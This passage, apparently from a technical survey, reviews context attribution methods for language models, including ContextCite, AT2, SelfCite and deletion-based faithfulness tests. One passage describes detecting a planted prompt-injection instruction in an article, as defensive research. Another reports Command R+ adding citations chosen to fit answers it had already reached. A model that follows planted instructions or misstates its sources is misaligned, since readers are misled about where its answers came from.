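In tests on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on both measures. Using 64, 128 or 256 runs improved the results further. Later comparisons also show gains from extra runs, but they measure whether the selected sentences are correct citations, not whether they predict the effects of deletion. *TokenShapley* (2025) reports F1 scores for ContextCite of 0.329 with 8 runs, 0.405 with 64 and 0.412 with 256 on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) found that ContextCite's average citation F1 on five datasets rose from 64.3 with 32 runs to 68.9 with 256. Their score, out of 100, combines how fully the cited sentences support each statement with how many of those sentences are relevant, as judged by GPT-4o.

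### When two sentences can replace each other, or need each other

A linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount whatever else is present. This fails when two sentences state the same fact, and also when the answer requires both. Suppose one memo gives the figure of €41,200 in two places. Another never states it, but reports last year's budget of €40,000 in one sentence and a 3% rise in another. Let the log-odds of the answer be 3 when the model has enough information and −6 when it does not. Fitting a linear model to all the possible subsets, without LASSO's penalty, gives:

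| Sentences present | Either is enough: actual | Either is enough: predicted | Both are needed: actual | Both are needed: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | −3.75 | −6 | −8.25 |
| One | 3 | 0.75 | −6 | −3.75 |
| Both | 3 | 5.25 | 3 | 0.75 |

Every sentence gets a weight of 4.5 in both memos, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether deleting one sentence would leave the answer intact or destroy it. The linear model predicts a fall of 4.5 in both cases, but the true falls are 0 and 9. For the duplicated sentences, a weight of 4.5 is still better than the zero that leave-one-out would give.

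More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the figure, only one random subset in 32 omits all five, and each sentence's weight falls to about 0.56. LASSO might then set some or all of the weights to zero, even though the answer depends entirely on those sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear assumption may fail when many sources contain the same information.

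One solution is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages the effect of adding a source over every order in which the sources could be added. The scores always add up to the total effect of the evidence, so each of the five copies gets a fifth of 9, or 1.8. But an exact calculation requires the response's probability for every subset of the sources. Six documents have 64 subsets and twenty have more than a million, which is why *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact method as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns against assuming that documents are independent, because those retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

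Shapley values do not distinguish the two memos, because each sentence gets 4.5 in both. Telling them apart requires a separate term for the combination of the two sentences. In the memo with duplicates, each sentence adds 9 and the combination subtracts 9. In the memo where both are needed, neither sentence adds anything alone and the combination adds 9. *SPEX* (2025) finds such terms without testing every combination. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of deletion significantly better than methods that give one score per source. In one context of 128 sentences, the most important three-way combination it found was exactly the three sentences people had marked.

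*ProxySPEX* (2025) achieves similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs by first fitting a set of decision trees to the results. It relies on the pattern that important combinations usually contain smaller ones that also matter, and it does worse when they do not. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up the remaining calculation by reading the combined effects directly from the trees. These methods describe the model's behaviour better, but a list of interacting sentences is harder to read than a ranking.

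### Cheaper methods

A search can reduce the number of runs when only a few passages matter. *TracLLM* (2025) scores groups of passages, discards the groups that contribute least, splits the remaining groups in half, and repeats. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which subset to try next, instead of choosing at random. AttriBoT, a 2024 method, approximates leave-one-out by reusing earlier computation, testing large blocks before small ones, and using a smaller model in place of the one under study.

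Attention offers a much larger saving. As a language model writes each token, its many attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information each head takes from them. Averaging these weights gives unreliable attributions. In the ContextCite experiments, the average came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suggest that the fault lies in treating all heads alike, because some copy relevant facts while others attend to unrelated text. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

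score of source i = sum over all heads of (learned coefficient of the head × its attention to source i)

AT2 learns its coefficients by predicting the effects of real deletions on 2,000 training examples, with 32 deletions each. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but happens only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run. After roughly 2,000 answers, AT2 has therefore used less computation in total than 32-run ContextCite. On both the top-k drop and the LDS, it performed about as well as ContextCite with many runs, and training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself. Unlike ContextCite, AT2 requires access to the model's internals.

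The same approach extends to images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses each head's attention to a region of an image to predict the effect of hiding that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, that is 1,152 numbers per region. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention to trace an output to planted text in a document.

Gradient methods estimate how much the response's probability would change if each input token changed slightly. They avoid repeated runs but need a backward pass through the model, which takes more time and memory than an ordinary run. The simple versions did worse than ContextCite and AT2. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds curvature, which is how the gradient changes. On 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens, the full version took 520 seconds and 47 GB of memory with a 14-billion-parameter model. An approximation reduced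 this to 375 seconds and 39 GB, while its AOPC, the average fall in probability over several deletion sizes, fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares four of the methods on the same questions. The table gives results for HotpotQA.

| Method | Approach | LDS, Llama 3 8B | LDS, Qwen3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Random subsets and a linear model | 0.87 | 0.87 | 45.2 |
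| AttriBoT | Approximate leave-one-out | 0.76 | 0.85 | 92.2 |
| TracLLM | Search by groups | 0.71 | 0.81 | 88.7 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley values from internal states | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3.5 |

ContextCite leads on the LDS and AttriBoT on the top-1 drop, but each test resembles the way the winning method works. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random subsets, which is what ContextCite is fitted to do. The top-1 drop is largest when a method finds the single most damaging deletion, which is the aim of leave-one-out. TokenShapley's low scores show that a method can be good at finding sentences that contain the answer but poor at predicting what happens when they are removed. In its own paper, TokenShapley was slightly better than 256-run ContextCite at finding the correct sentences on Natural Questions (0.417 against 0.412). In the later comparison on the same dataset,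 its LDS with Llama 3 8B was 0.43, while ContextCite's was 0.89.

Deletion also misses influence that passes through the model's own earlier text. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the sentence before it. Deleting the birth date from the context may leave the age just as likely, because the year is still in the response. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) records how much each generated token depends on everything before it, then traces the influence back to the prompt. *Tokengeist* (2026) similarly traces influence through long conversations, one turn at a time. With averaged attention or AT2 as the underlying method, this tracing raised the F1 score for recovering the correct links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points.

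### When the model already knows the content

A passage can also get a low score because the model already knows what it contains. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this directly with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Each question comes with six passages, three from a collection that the researchers later use to train the model further and three from a collection that they hold back. They compare the attribution scores before and after this training.

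The three methods that score passages by the response's probability generally gave lower scores after the training. The passages' rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56 across all the methods and models, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some of the rankings agreed little more than random ones would. Part of this change may be noise in the methods rather than an effect of the new knowledge.

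The researchers then adapted each method to predict whether a passage came from the training collection. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or merely familiar to the model.

Whether such a low score is a mistake depends on the purpose of the method. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* treats it as a mistake because a system might discard a passage that a reader needs to verify the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider it correct, though unintuitive, because ContextCite measures what the response depended on, and a response that the model could have given from memory did not depend on the passage.

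### Supporting a statement and causing it

This disagreement comes from two meanings of attribution. Attributing a statement to a passage can mean that the passage supports the statement, or that it caused the model to make the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, following earlier work by Worledge and colleagues, call these corroborative and contributive attribution.

A planted instruction can cause a statement without supporting it, so looking for passages that support the answer would be a poor way to find such an instruction. In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took an article about Transformers comics and inserted an instruction to mention the transformer architecture, a design for language models. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini.

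The two kinds of attribution are useful together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced an answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences supported it. This predicted the answer's correctness considerably better than asking the model to check the answer against the whole context. If the sentences that influenced an answer do not support it, the answer is suspect, even if other parts of the context agree with it.

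Some systems called attribution methods measure only how well sources support an answer. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources in AI-generated search results, splits an answer into key points and has a model rate how well each source supports each point. It then calculates exact Shapley values from the ratings. It never deletes a source, so a passage can get full credit even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

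Relevance is an even weaker guide to what caused an answer. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built sets of documents in which two contained different correct answers and the rest were padding. They compared measures of relevance with a leave-one-out test, which removes a document and divides the resulting fall in the response's log-probability by the response's length. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a method ranks a document containing an answer above a padding document, so 0.5 is chance level.

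When the padding documents came from unrelated questions, the relevance measures scored close to 1.0 with 24 documents, ahead of leave-one-out at 0.829. But when the padding was on the same topic and lacked the answer, the relevance measures fell to chance. With three documents, a standard keyword measure scored 0.444 and a measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.484, while leave-one-out scored 0.876. A benchmark with only unrelated padding would therefore have favoured methods that could not distinguish the passage containing the answer from others on the same topic.

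Liu and colleagues also tested sets in which several documents contained the same answer. The documents that leave-one-out ranked highest covered 79.2% of the correct answers, compared with about 65% for a random ranking and 75% for ContextCite. This is surprisingly good given leave-one-out's weakness with duplicates, but the test assumes that the model used the documents containing the answers. When the model wrote its own response, the method also flagged up to 37% of the padding documents as used, though some of them may have affected the wording.

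### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Systems that write an answer first and then search for documents to cite fail this test by design. The harder case is a model that reads the documents, answers, and adds the citations itself.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. In its standard procedure, the model predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes the answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. The researchers gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to the end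 of another document, and asked the question again. They took a citation of the altered document for that phrase as a sign that the model was matching words to an answer it had already reached.

| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

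The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. With random documents, it did so in 12% of cases (116 of 936).

The model was far more likely to cite a document with a planted phrase when the rest of the document was relevant than when it was random, which shows that matching words alone don't explain the citations. This makes the result harder to interpret, because even a careful reader might see a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" as weak support for the answer. The document originally cited could also still be in the input, and the model may have used it to write the answer and then cited both.

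The experiment shows how often a planted phrase attracts a citation. It doesn't show how many ordinary citations have nothing to do with the answer, so it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, or chosen to fit an existing answer. The much lower rates in Khan and Bhuyan's later tests suggest that the result varies greatly with the model and the design. Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary. It assumes that the extra words don't change how the model produces its answer, which they did not check.

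### SelfCite: rewarding citations that match dependence

Instead of testing citations afterwards, Chuang and colleagues train a model to cite the sentences on which its statements depend. Their method, SelfCite, calculates a reward from the model's own probabilities, so it requires no human judgements of the citations. Let r be a statement in the response, C the full context and E the cited sentences. The reward adds a necessity term and a sufficiency term:

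necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The two terms are comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a logarithmic scale, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better. The log probability under the full context, log p(r | C), appears once with each sign and cancels. Computing the reward therefore takes only two runs, one with the cited sentences alone and one with the rest of the context.

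In the memo example used for erasure tests, the probability of "€41,200" was 0.95 with the key sentence alone and 0.001 without it. The reward for citing that sentence is therefore log 0.95 − log 0.001, or about 6.86. The reward for citing an irrelevant sentence would be strongly negative, because the answer is unlikely given only that sentence and likely given the rest of the memo.

The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-10 selection. The model writes its response as usual. For each statement, it then produces ten possible citations, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. On average, only about five of the ten are distinct.

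This slows every response, so Chuang and colleagues also train the model to produce the better citations directly. They take 2,000 documents with questions, generate responses, and improve the citations by best-of-10 selection. Each training pair contains two versions of the same response, one with the original citations, labelled as worse, and one with the selected citations, labelled as better. They then train the model with SimPO, a preference-training method that makes the better version more likely relative to the worse one.

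They began with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had already trained on about 45,000 examples with citations. The table gives the average citation F1 over the five datasets.

| System | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 | 100.8 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With best-of-10 selection | 77.5 | 93.4 |
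| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With both | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The gap between 79.1 and 68.9 overstates SelfCite's advantage over ContextCite. SelfCite was applied to LongCite-8B, which was already ahead of ContextCite, while the ContextCite results come from the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained on annotated citations. In a fairer comparison, Chuang and colleagues trained the Llama model on 11,000 examples with citations chosen by ContextCite. It scored 65.7, and SelfCite's selection and preference training together raised this to 71.5.

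The reward measures dependence, but the F1 score is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support each statement. The results therefore show that choosing citations by dependence also improves how well they support the statements, but they do not directly measure how much more closely the citations match what the model's statements depend on.

Both terms contribute to the improvement. On HotpotQA, best-of-10 selection raised the F1 score from 64.1 to 66.6 with the necessity term alone, 67.0 with the sufficiency term alone and 68.8 with both. Always choosing the longest citation gave only 65.1.

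### Keeping citations short

SelfCite's reward can favour citing too much. If the model cites the entire memo, the reward compares the full memo (0.96) with no memo at all (0.0001) and comes to 9.17. Citing only the one correct sentence gives 6.86, because last year's budget stays in the memo and helps the model guess. Similarly, if two sentences state the same figure, citing only one gives almost no reward because the other remains, while citing both gives a high reward. To limit overcitation, best-of-10 selection rejects any citation longer than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence.

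Even with this limit, the selected citations tend to be slightly longer than the originals. A model trained on the pairs can learn to prefer longer citations without learning which sentences to cite. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues use length balancing, which adds random nearby sentences to the original citation when it is the shorter one. Both citations then contain a similar number of sentences, so length no longer identifies the better one.

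Without length balancing, preference training lowered the model's F1 score on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 60.5 and the share of its citations that were relevant from 77.9% to 62.9%. With length balancing, it raised the F1 score to 71.5 and the share of relevant citations to 82.3%. Citations averaged 152.9 tokens without balancing and 105.7 with it.

Balancing only partly solves the problem, since 105.7 tokens is still well above the original 83.5. Citations also grew longer with more training data, reaching 195.2 tokens with 8,000 examples, while the F1 score fell back to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues suggest that with longer training the model drifts from the responses in the training data and overfits to biases in the pairs.

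### Training the citation and training the answer

SelfCite changes which sentences the model cites without directly changing the answer. Best-of-10 selection replaces only the citations. In preference training, the two versions in each pair contain the same statements, so the comparison doesn't favour one answer over another. Training could still change the answers indirectly, but their average correctness barely moved (69.6 before and 69.8 after).

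A model that ignores a document and answers from memory can therefore keep doing so after this training. To make its answers depend more on the document, the training would have to compare different answers, or the same answer with and without the evidence, and adjust the answer itself.

The reward is also least informative when the model is relying on memory. In the Canberra example, the probability of the answer was 0.98 with the key sentence alone and 0.97 without it, so the reward for citing that sentence is just 0.01. The reward for citing a sentence about the city's climate is −0.03, because the probability was 0.95 with that sentence alone and 0.98 without it. The correct citation still gets the higher reward, but the difference is so small that a slight change in wording could reverse the order. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* criticises SelfCite's reward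 because a low score may reflect the model's knowledge and not the quality of the citation.

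## How deletion distorts the test by producing unnatural inputs

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and SelfCite's reward all use a fall in an answer's probability to measure what the deleted text contributed. But deletion can also leave text that is ungrammatical or refers to things that are no longer there. Such an input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model saw in training. The probability may then fall because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

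### Two effects in one number

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured both effects in an image classifier called ResNet-50. It labelled 76.68% of test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a fixed average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs damaged in the same way, and these copies reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed:

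total fall (76.2 points) = lost information (13.2) + unfamiliar input (63.0)

The split is approximate, because the new copies may have learned to use pixels that the original network ignored. Even so, someone who saw only the fall to 0.5% would have badly overestimated how much information the deleted pixels carried.

Deleting words can distort the test. If a tester removes "superb" from "The acting is superb", a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative must still label the fragment "The acting is". Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, describe two reviews that are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". Deleting the last word leaves the same text, so the model must give both the same label. If that label is "positive", "good" seems to have had no effect on the first review's label, while "bad" seems to have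 decided the second's.

In a longer document, deletion can change what the remaining sentences mean. Suppose a memo reads: "The Lisbon office moved in May. The Porto office opened in June. Its travel budget is €41,200." Deleting the middle sentence leaves the memo fluent but assigns the budget to Lisbon. A model asked for Porto's budget will probably stop answering "€41,200", although the deleted sentence did not contain the figure.

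With images, the shape of the deletion can suggest an answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, covered parts of a flatworm photograph with black squares. ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of squares. It gave a wrong label whether they covered the most important regions, the least important ones or random ones.

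Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that the score depends on things nobody expects it to measure, such as the random numbers from which training started. They think this identifies the problem more accurately than saying that the score mixes the effect of losing evidence with the effect of seeing an unnatural input. For a single trained model, they argue, confidence clearly fell because the tester changed the input, and asking how the model would have responded if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

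A tester can "delete" a word by replacing it with a mask token, a symbol that stands for hidden text. If a model learned to label single words as positive or negative without ever seeing that symbol, its response to the symbol is largely accidental. Suppose one training run gives the symbol a 0.90 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.20. If both models rate "superb" at 0.98, deleting the word lowers the probability by 0.08 in the first model and by 0.78 in the second, although they treat the word identically. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) warns that developers can also exploit these arbitrary responses to inflate deletion scores.

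### What replaces the deleted part, and how much of it

A tester can delete a word and close the gap, replace it with a mask token or other text, or leave it in place and block the model from attending to it. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in masked words. They removed the same randomly chosen words each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. It was up to 4.72 percentage points lower when they closed the gap, with RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews, and up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced each word's internal representation with zeros, with BERT.

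The order changes for models that learn by predicting the next word, as current chatbots do. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model of this type. They used an off-the-shelf version that follows instructions and trained another to classify film-review sentences. They counted an altered sentence as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing which words to alter.

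| What replaced the words | Off-the-shelf version, share unfamiliar | Version trained on the task, share unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Nothing, with attention set to zero | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Nothing, with the gap closed | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Text written by another model | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

Mask tokens were among the best choices for BERT and RoBERTa but among the worst for the off-the-shelf Gemma, which had not learned to fill in masks. The low figures for the other version of Gemma show only that it did not assign the altered sentences a low probability as text. It may still not have responded to them sensibly.

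Deleted image regions can be replaced with black, grey, blurred or random pixels. Jain and colleagues used LIME to rank image regions by importance, repeating the ranking with eight different colours to hide the regions. For ResNet-50, the top regions under different colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. A completely blank image is also a replacement, and it differs from sending no image or telling the model that the image is missing.

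Jain and colleagues found a cleaner way to delete parts of an image for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The tester can drop patches from the set instead of painting over them. The model mostly kept its original label even when large parts of the image were gone, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Dropping patches requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only upload a picture still has to cover part of it.

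The amount removed also matters. When a quarter of the image was blacked out, ResNet-50's labels were largely irrelevant to the picture. Masked language models typically train with 12% or 15% of the words hidden, but a full erasure test can hide up to 100%.

An input can also be unfamiliar to the model before any words are deleted. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one type of review and calculated normalised comprehensiveness on others. They expected lower scores on the unfamiliar reviews but often found higher ones, even for words chosen at random. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, random deletion scored 0.12 on Yelp, 0.17 on film-review sentences and 0.19 on longer film reviews. They therefore recommend trusting an explanation method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random deletion on that text.

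### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a general test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It checks whether a method for ranking pixels by importance finds the ones that matter:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each damaged set, five times over.
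4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

If a ranking of features by importance is good, deleting the top-ranked features should lower accuracy faster than deleting random ones. Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining the model after deletion helps, using a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly when the model wasn't retrained, which made the ranking look good. When it was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

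On photographs, the common ranking methods tested did no better than random deletion. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it. The experiments required training five networks on each of 540 modified sets of images. Repeating this much training with a large language model would be impractical.

ROAR's more basic limitation is that it tests new networks, not the one that produced the ranking. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But the new networks can learn to use substitutes that the original never used. If the same information appears elsewhere in the image, accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone. ROAR also needs a whole dataset, so it cannot show what a single answer depended on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's scores have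 a persistent bias related to how blurred the importance maps are.

### Making deletion familiar in advance

Developers can avoid testing a substitute for the model by training the model itself on incomplete inputs before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. In a separate check, accuracy on inputs with missing words was up to 22.9 points higher than for a normally trained model. After this training, the choice of what replaced the missing words made almost no difference.

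Comprehensiveness scores were often much lower after this training. On FEVER, the average for LIME's rationales fell from 33.86 to 22.06 percentage points of probability. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores, because deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the model has never seen shortened inputs. That is probably part of the explanation, but the training also taught the model to guess from whatever was left, because each shortened copy kept its label even when the deletion had removed all the evidence for it. A model that guesses this way would depend less on any particular words, which would also lower its scores.

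In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) extended the method to any amount of deletion. They left half of each small training batch unchanged and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in each of the other examples. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy across 16 datasets, though it needed about twice as many passes through the data. When every word was masked, normally trained models did worse than if they had always chosen the most common label, while the models trained on masked text reached that baseline.

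They also tested directly whether the masked inputs were familiar to the model. Their statistical test compares the model's internal state on a masked input with its states on held-out, randomly masked examples. A low p-value means the input looks unfamiliar. Only the models trained on masked text passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, only that the test found no difference. Still, earlier researchers had just assumed that their repairs solved the problem.

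This repair doesn't help an outside auditor who receives a finished model. Madsen and colleagues also developed it for models that classify text, and they expect it to be harder for models that generate text. For generative models, they mention the simpler idea of saying in the prompt that some of the content may be redacted. This explains the gaps, but it also signals that information is missing, which may change the model's answer.

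### A separate evaluator

Some explanation systems train two networks together. One selects a few words or pixels as the rationale, and the other predicts the label from that selection alone. The networks can develop a code in which the selection reveals the label without being evidence for it. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, the selector picks a full stop whenever the label is "positive" and a comma whenever it is "negative", so the second network can predict the label perfectly from punctuation.

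*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces a check called EVAL-X to detect this. EVAL-X trains a third network, the evaluator, to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. The evaluator isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. The tester then gives the evaluator only the rationale and measures its accuracy.

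In one experiment, L2X selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its second network identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The evaluator's accuracy on the same selections was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR could miss this problem because a network retrained on the selected pixels can also learn which pixels stand for which digits.

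EVAL-X solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs for the evaluator, but Hase and colleagues object that the result may not apply to the model under test. In the Canberra example, an evaluator would correctly rate the key sentence as strong evidence for the answer even if the model had answered entirely from memory. EVAL-X therefore measures how well a rationale supports the label, not whether the model's answer depended on it.

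### Filling the gap with natural text

Another fix is to replace the deleted words with fluent text, so that the input still looks normal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train a second model, the editor, to do this. In training, the editor is given sentences with 5% to 50% of their words masked, along with the correct label, and learns to reproduce the originals. In the test, it fills the gaps so that the sentence fits a different label. They start by masking the 10% of words that an explanation method ranks highest and add 10% at a time until the classifier's prediction changes or half the words are masked. A better ranking should require fewer replacements. On film-review sentences, one simple gradient method required replacing 33.5% of the words on average, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking.

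This procedure keeps inputs natural, but it swaps evidence rather than deleting it, because the new text supports a different answer. If the tester only wants to remove evidence, an editor trained to restore hidden words may put it back. Given "___ is the capital of Australia", any capable model will write "Canberra", and the tester will be comparing the passage with itself. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not measure how often editors restore deleted information, and their test discourages it by asking for a different label.

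A natural replacement can also add new evidence. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, one of which averages the model's predictions over many plausible ways of filling the gaps. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 percentage points below the best method's. This may be because a plausible substitute for "superb" is often "terrible", which counts against the original label instead of just removing support for it.

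Newer tests therefore make more controlled edits. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to write realistic changes instead of deleting words or replacing them at random. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each passage with a minimally changed version that lacks the information needed to answer. The model should answer from the first version and abstain on the second. Such edits still need checking, because even fluent ones may not be neutral. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that other language models respond to, for example because they prefer their own style. The paper bases this warning on earlier findings and does not measure how much these patterns distort deletion tests.

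### Whole passages and large language models

Most of these experiments remove words or pixels from the input of a small classifier. Removing one of ten retrieved passages from a large language model's input should cause much less distortion, because the other nine stay intact and still form a normal input. The control deletions by Vohra and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues support this, since removing a passage without the answer or covering random lines of a document changed few answers.

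Adding irrelevant text also has little effect on average. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) inserted irrelevant context into statistics questions and collected 30 answers with it and 30 without it from each of 26 models. The change in the number of correct answers centred near zero for every model, though some individual answers may have changed.

Even when whole passages are deleted, the resulting changes in length and position can affect the model's answer. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) studied questions that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had answered incorrectly from retrieved passages. Where supporting text was missing, adding it corrected 32.8% of the answers. Deleting passages that did not support the answer corrected 13.6%. These edits also changed the length of the input. In a related sample, adding support lengthened it by about 57 tokens, and deleting passages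 shortened it by about 451.

Du therefore used sham edits as a placebo in that sample. These put unrelated passages where the support had been added, and material of the same length where passages had been deleted. Total lengths differed by less than 0.2 tokens on average. With length and position matched, adding support had an effect of 22.3 percentage points, and removing unhelpful passages had an effect of 10.1 percentage points. Both effects are smaller than the uncontrolled ones, but the samples differed, so the gap doesn't measure the distortion exactly. In both cases, most of the effect appears to come from the content.

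Deletions inside a passage are more worrying because they can leave broken sentences and dangling pronouns. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that unnatural text may cause a language model to refuse to answer, which a tester could mistake for a sign that the deleted text mattered. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests, a high share of inputs were unfamiliar to an instruction-following model, but that model had only about two billion parameters and the tests altered single words. Neither result shows how strongly a frontier model reacts to a missing sentence, so testers have to check this for the model and documents they use.

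### Deleting irrelevant text of the same length

The simplest check is a second deletion that should not matter, like the one Vohra and colleagues used. The tester can subtract its effect:

adjusted effect = fall after deleting the evidence − fall after deleting irrelevant text of equal length

Suppose the probability of "€41,200" is 0.96 with the whole memo, 0.30 without the key sentence and 0.90 without an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The probability falls by 0.66 in the first deletion and 0.06 in the second, so the adjusted effect is 0.60. Subtracting the falls assumes that the effects of losing the evidence and disrupting the text add together, which is only an approximation.

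Deleting the control sentence should disrupt the text about as much as deleting the evidence does. If only the evidence deletion leaves a dangling pronoun, for example, the control will underestimate how much the disruption itself affects the model's answer. Alternatively, the tester can repair the grammar in both versions.

The text deleted as a control must also be irrelevant. Du deleted a passage only if it was not from an article listed as support, did not contain the answer or an annotated supporting sentence, and, according to a second model, did not imply either of them. Even so, deleting such passages corrected some wrong answers, presumably because the passages had been distracting the model. Deleting "irrelevant" text can therefore raise the probability of the right answer. The control's fall in probability is then negative, and subtracting it from the fall caused by deleting the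 evidence would exaggerate the importance of the evidence. Reporting the spread across several control deletions makes this visible.

### Comparing the change with harmless rewording

A model may also change its answer simply because the wording changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning changed almost as many answers (14.1%), so the first result does not by itself show gender bias.

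As a control, they have a language model reword the original prompt, changing the same share of tokens as the edit under study, to within half a percentage point where possible. The shares need to match because larger rewordings change answers more often. When they raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another.

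For each prompt i, they then compare two distances:

Δᵢ = d(original, edit under study) − d(original, rewording)

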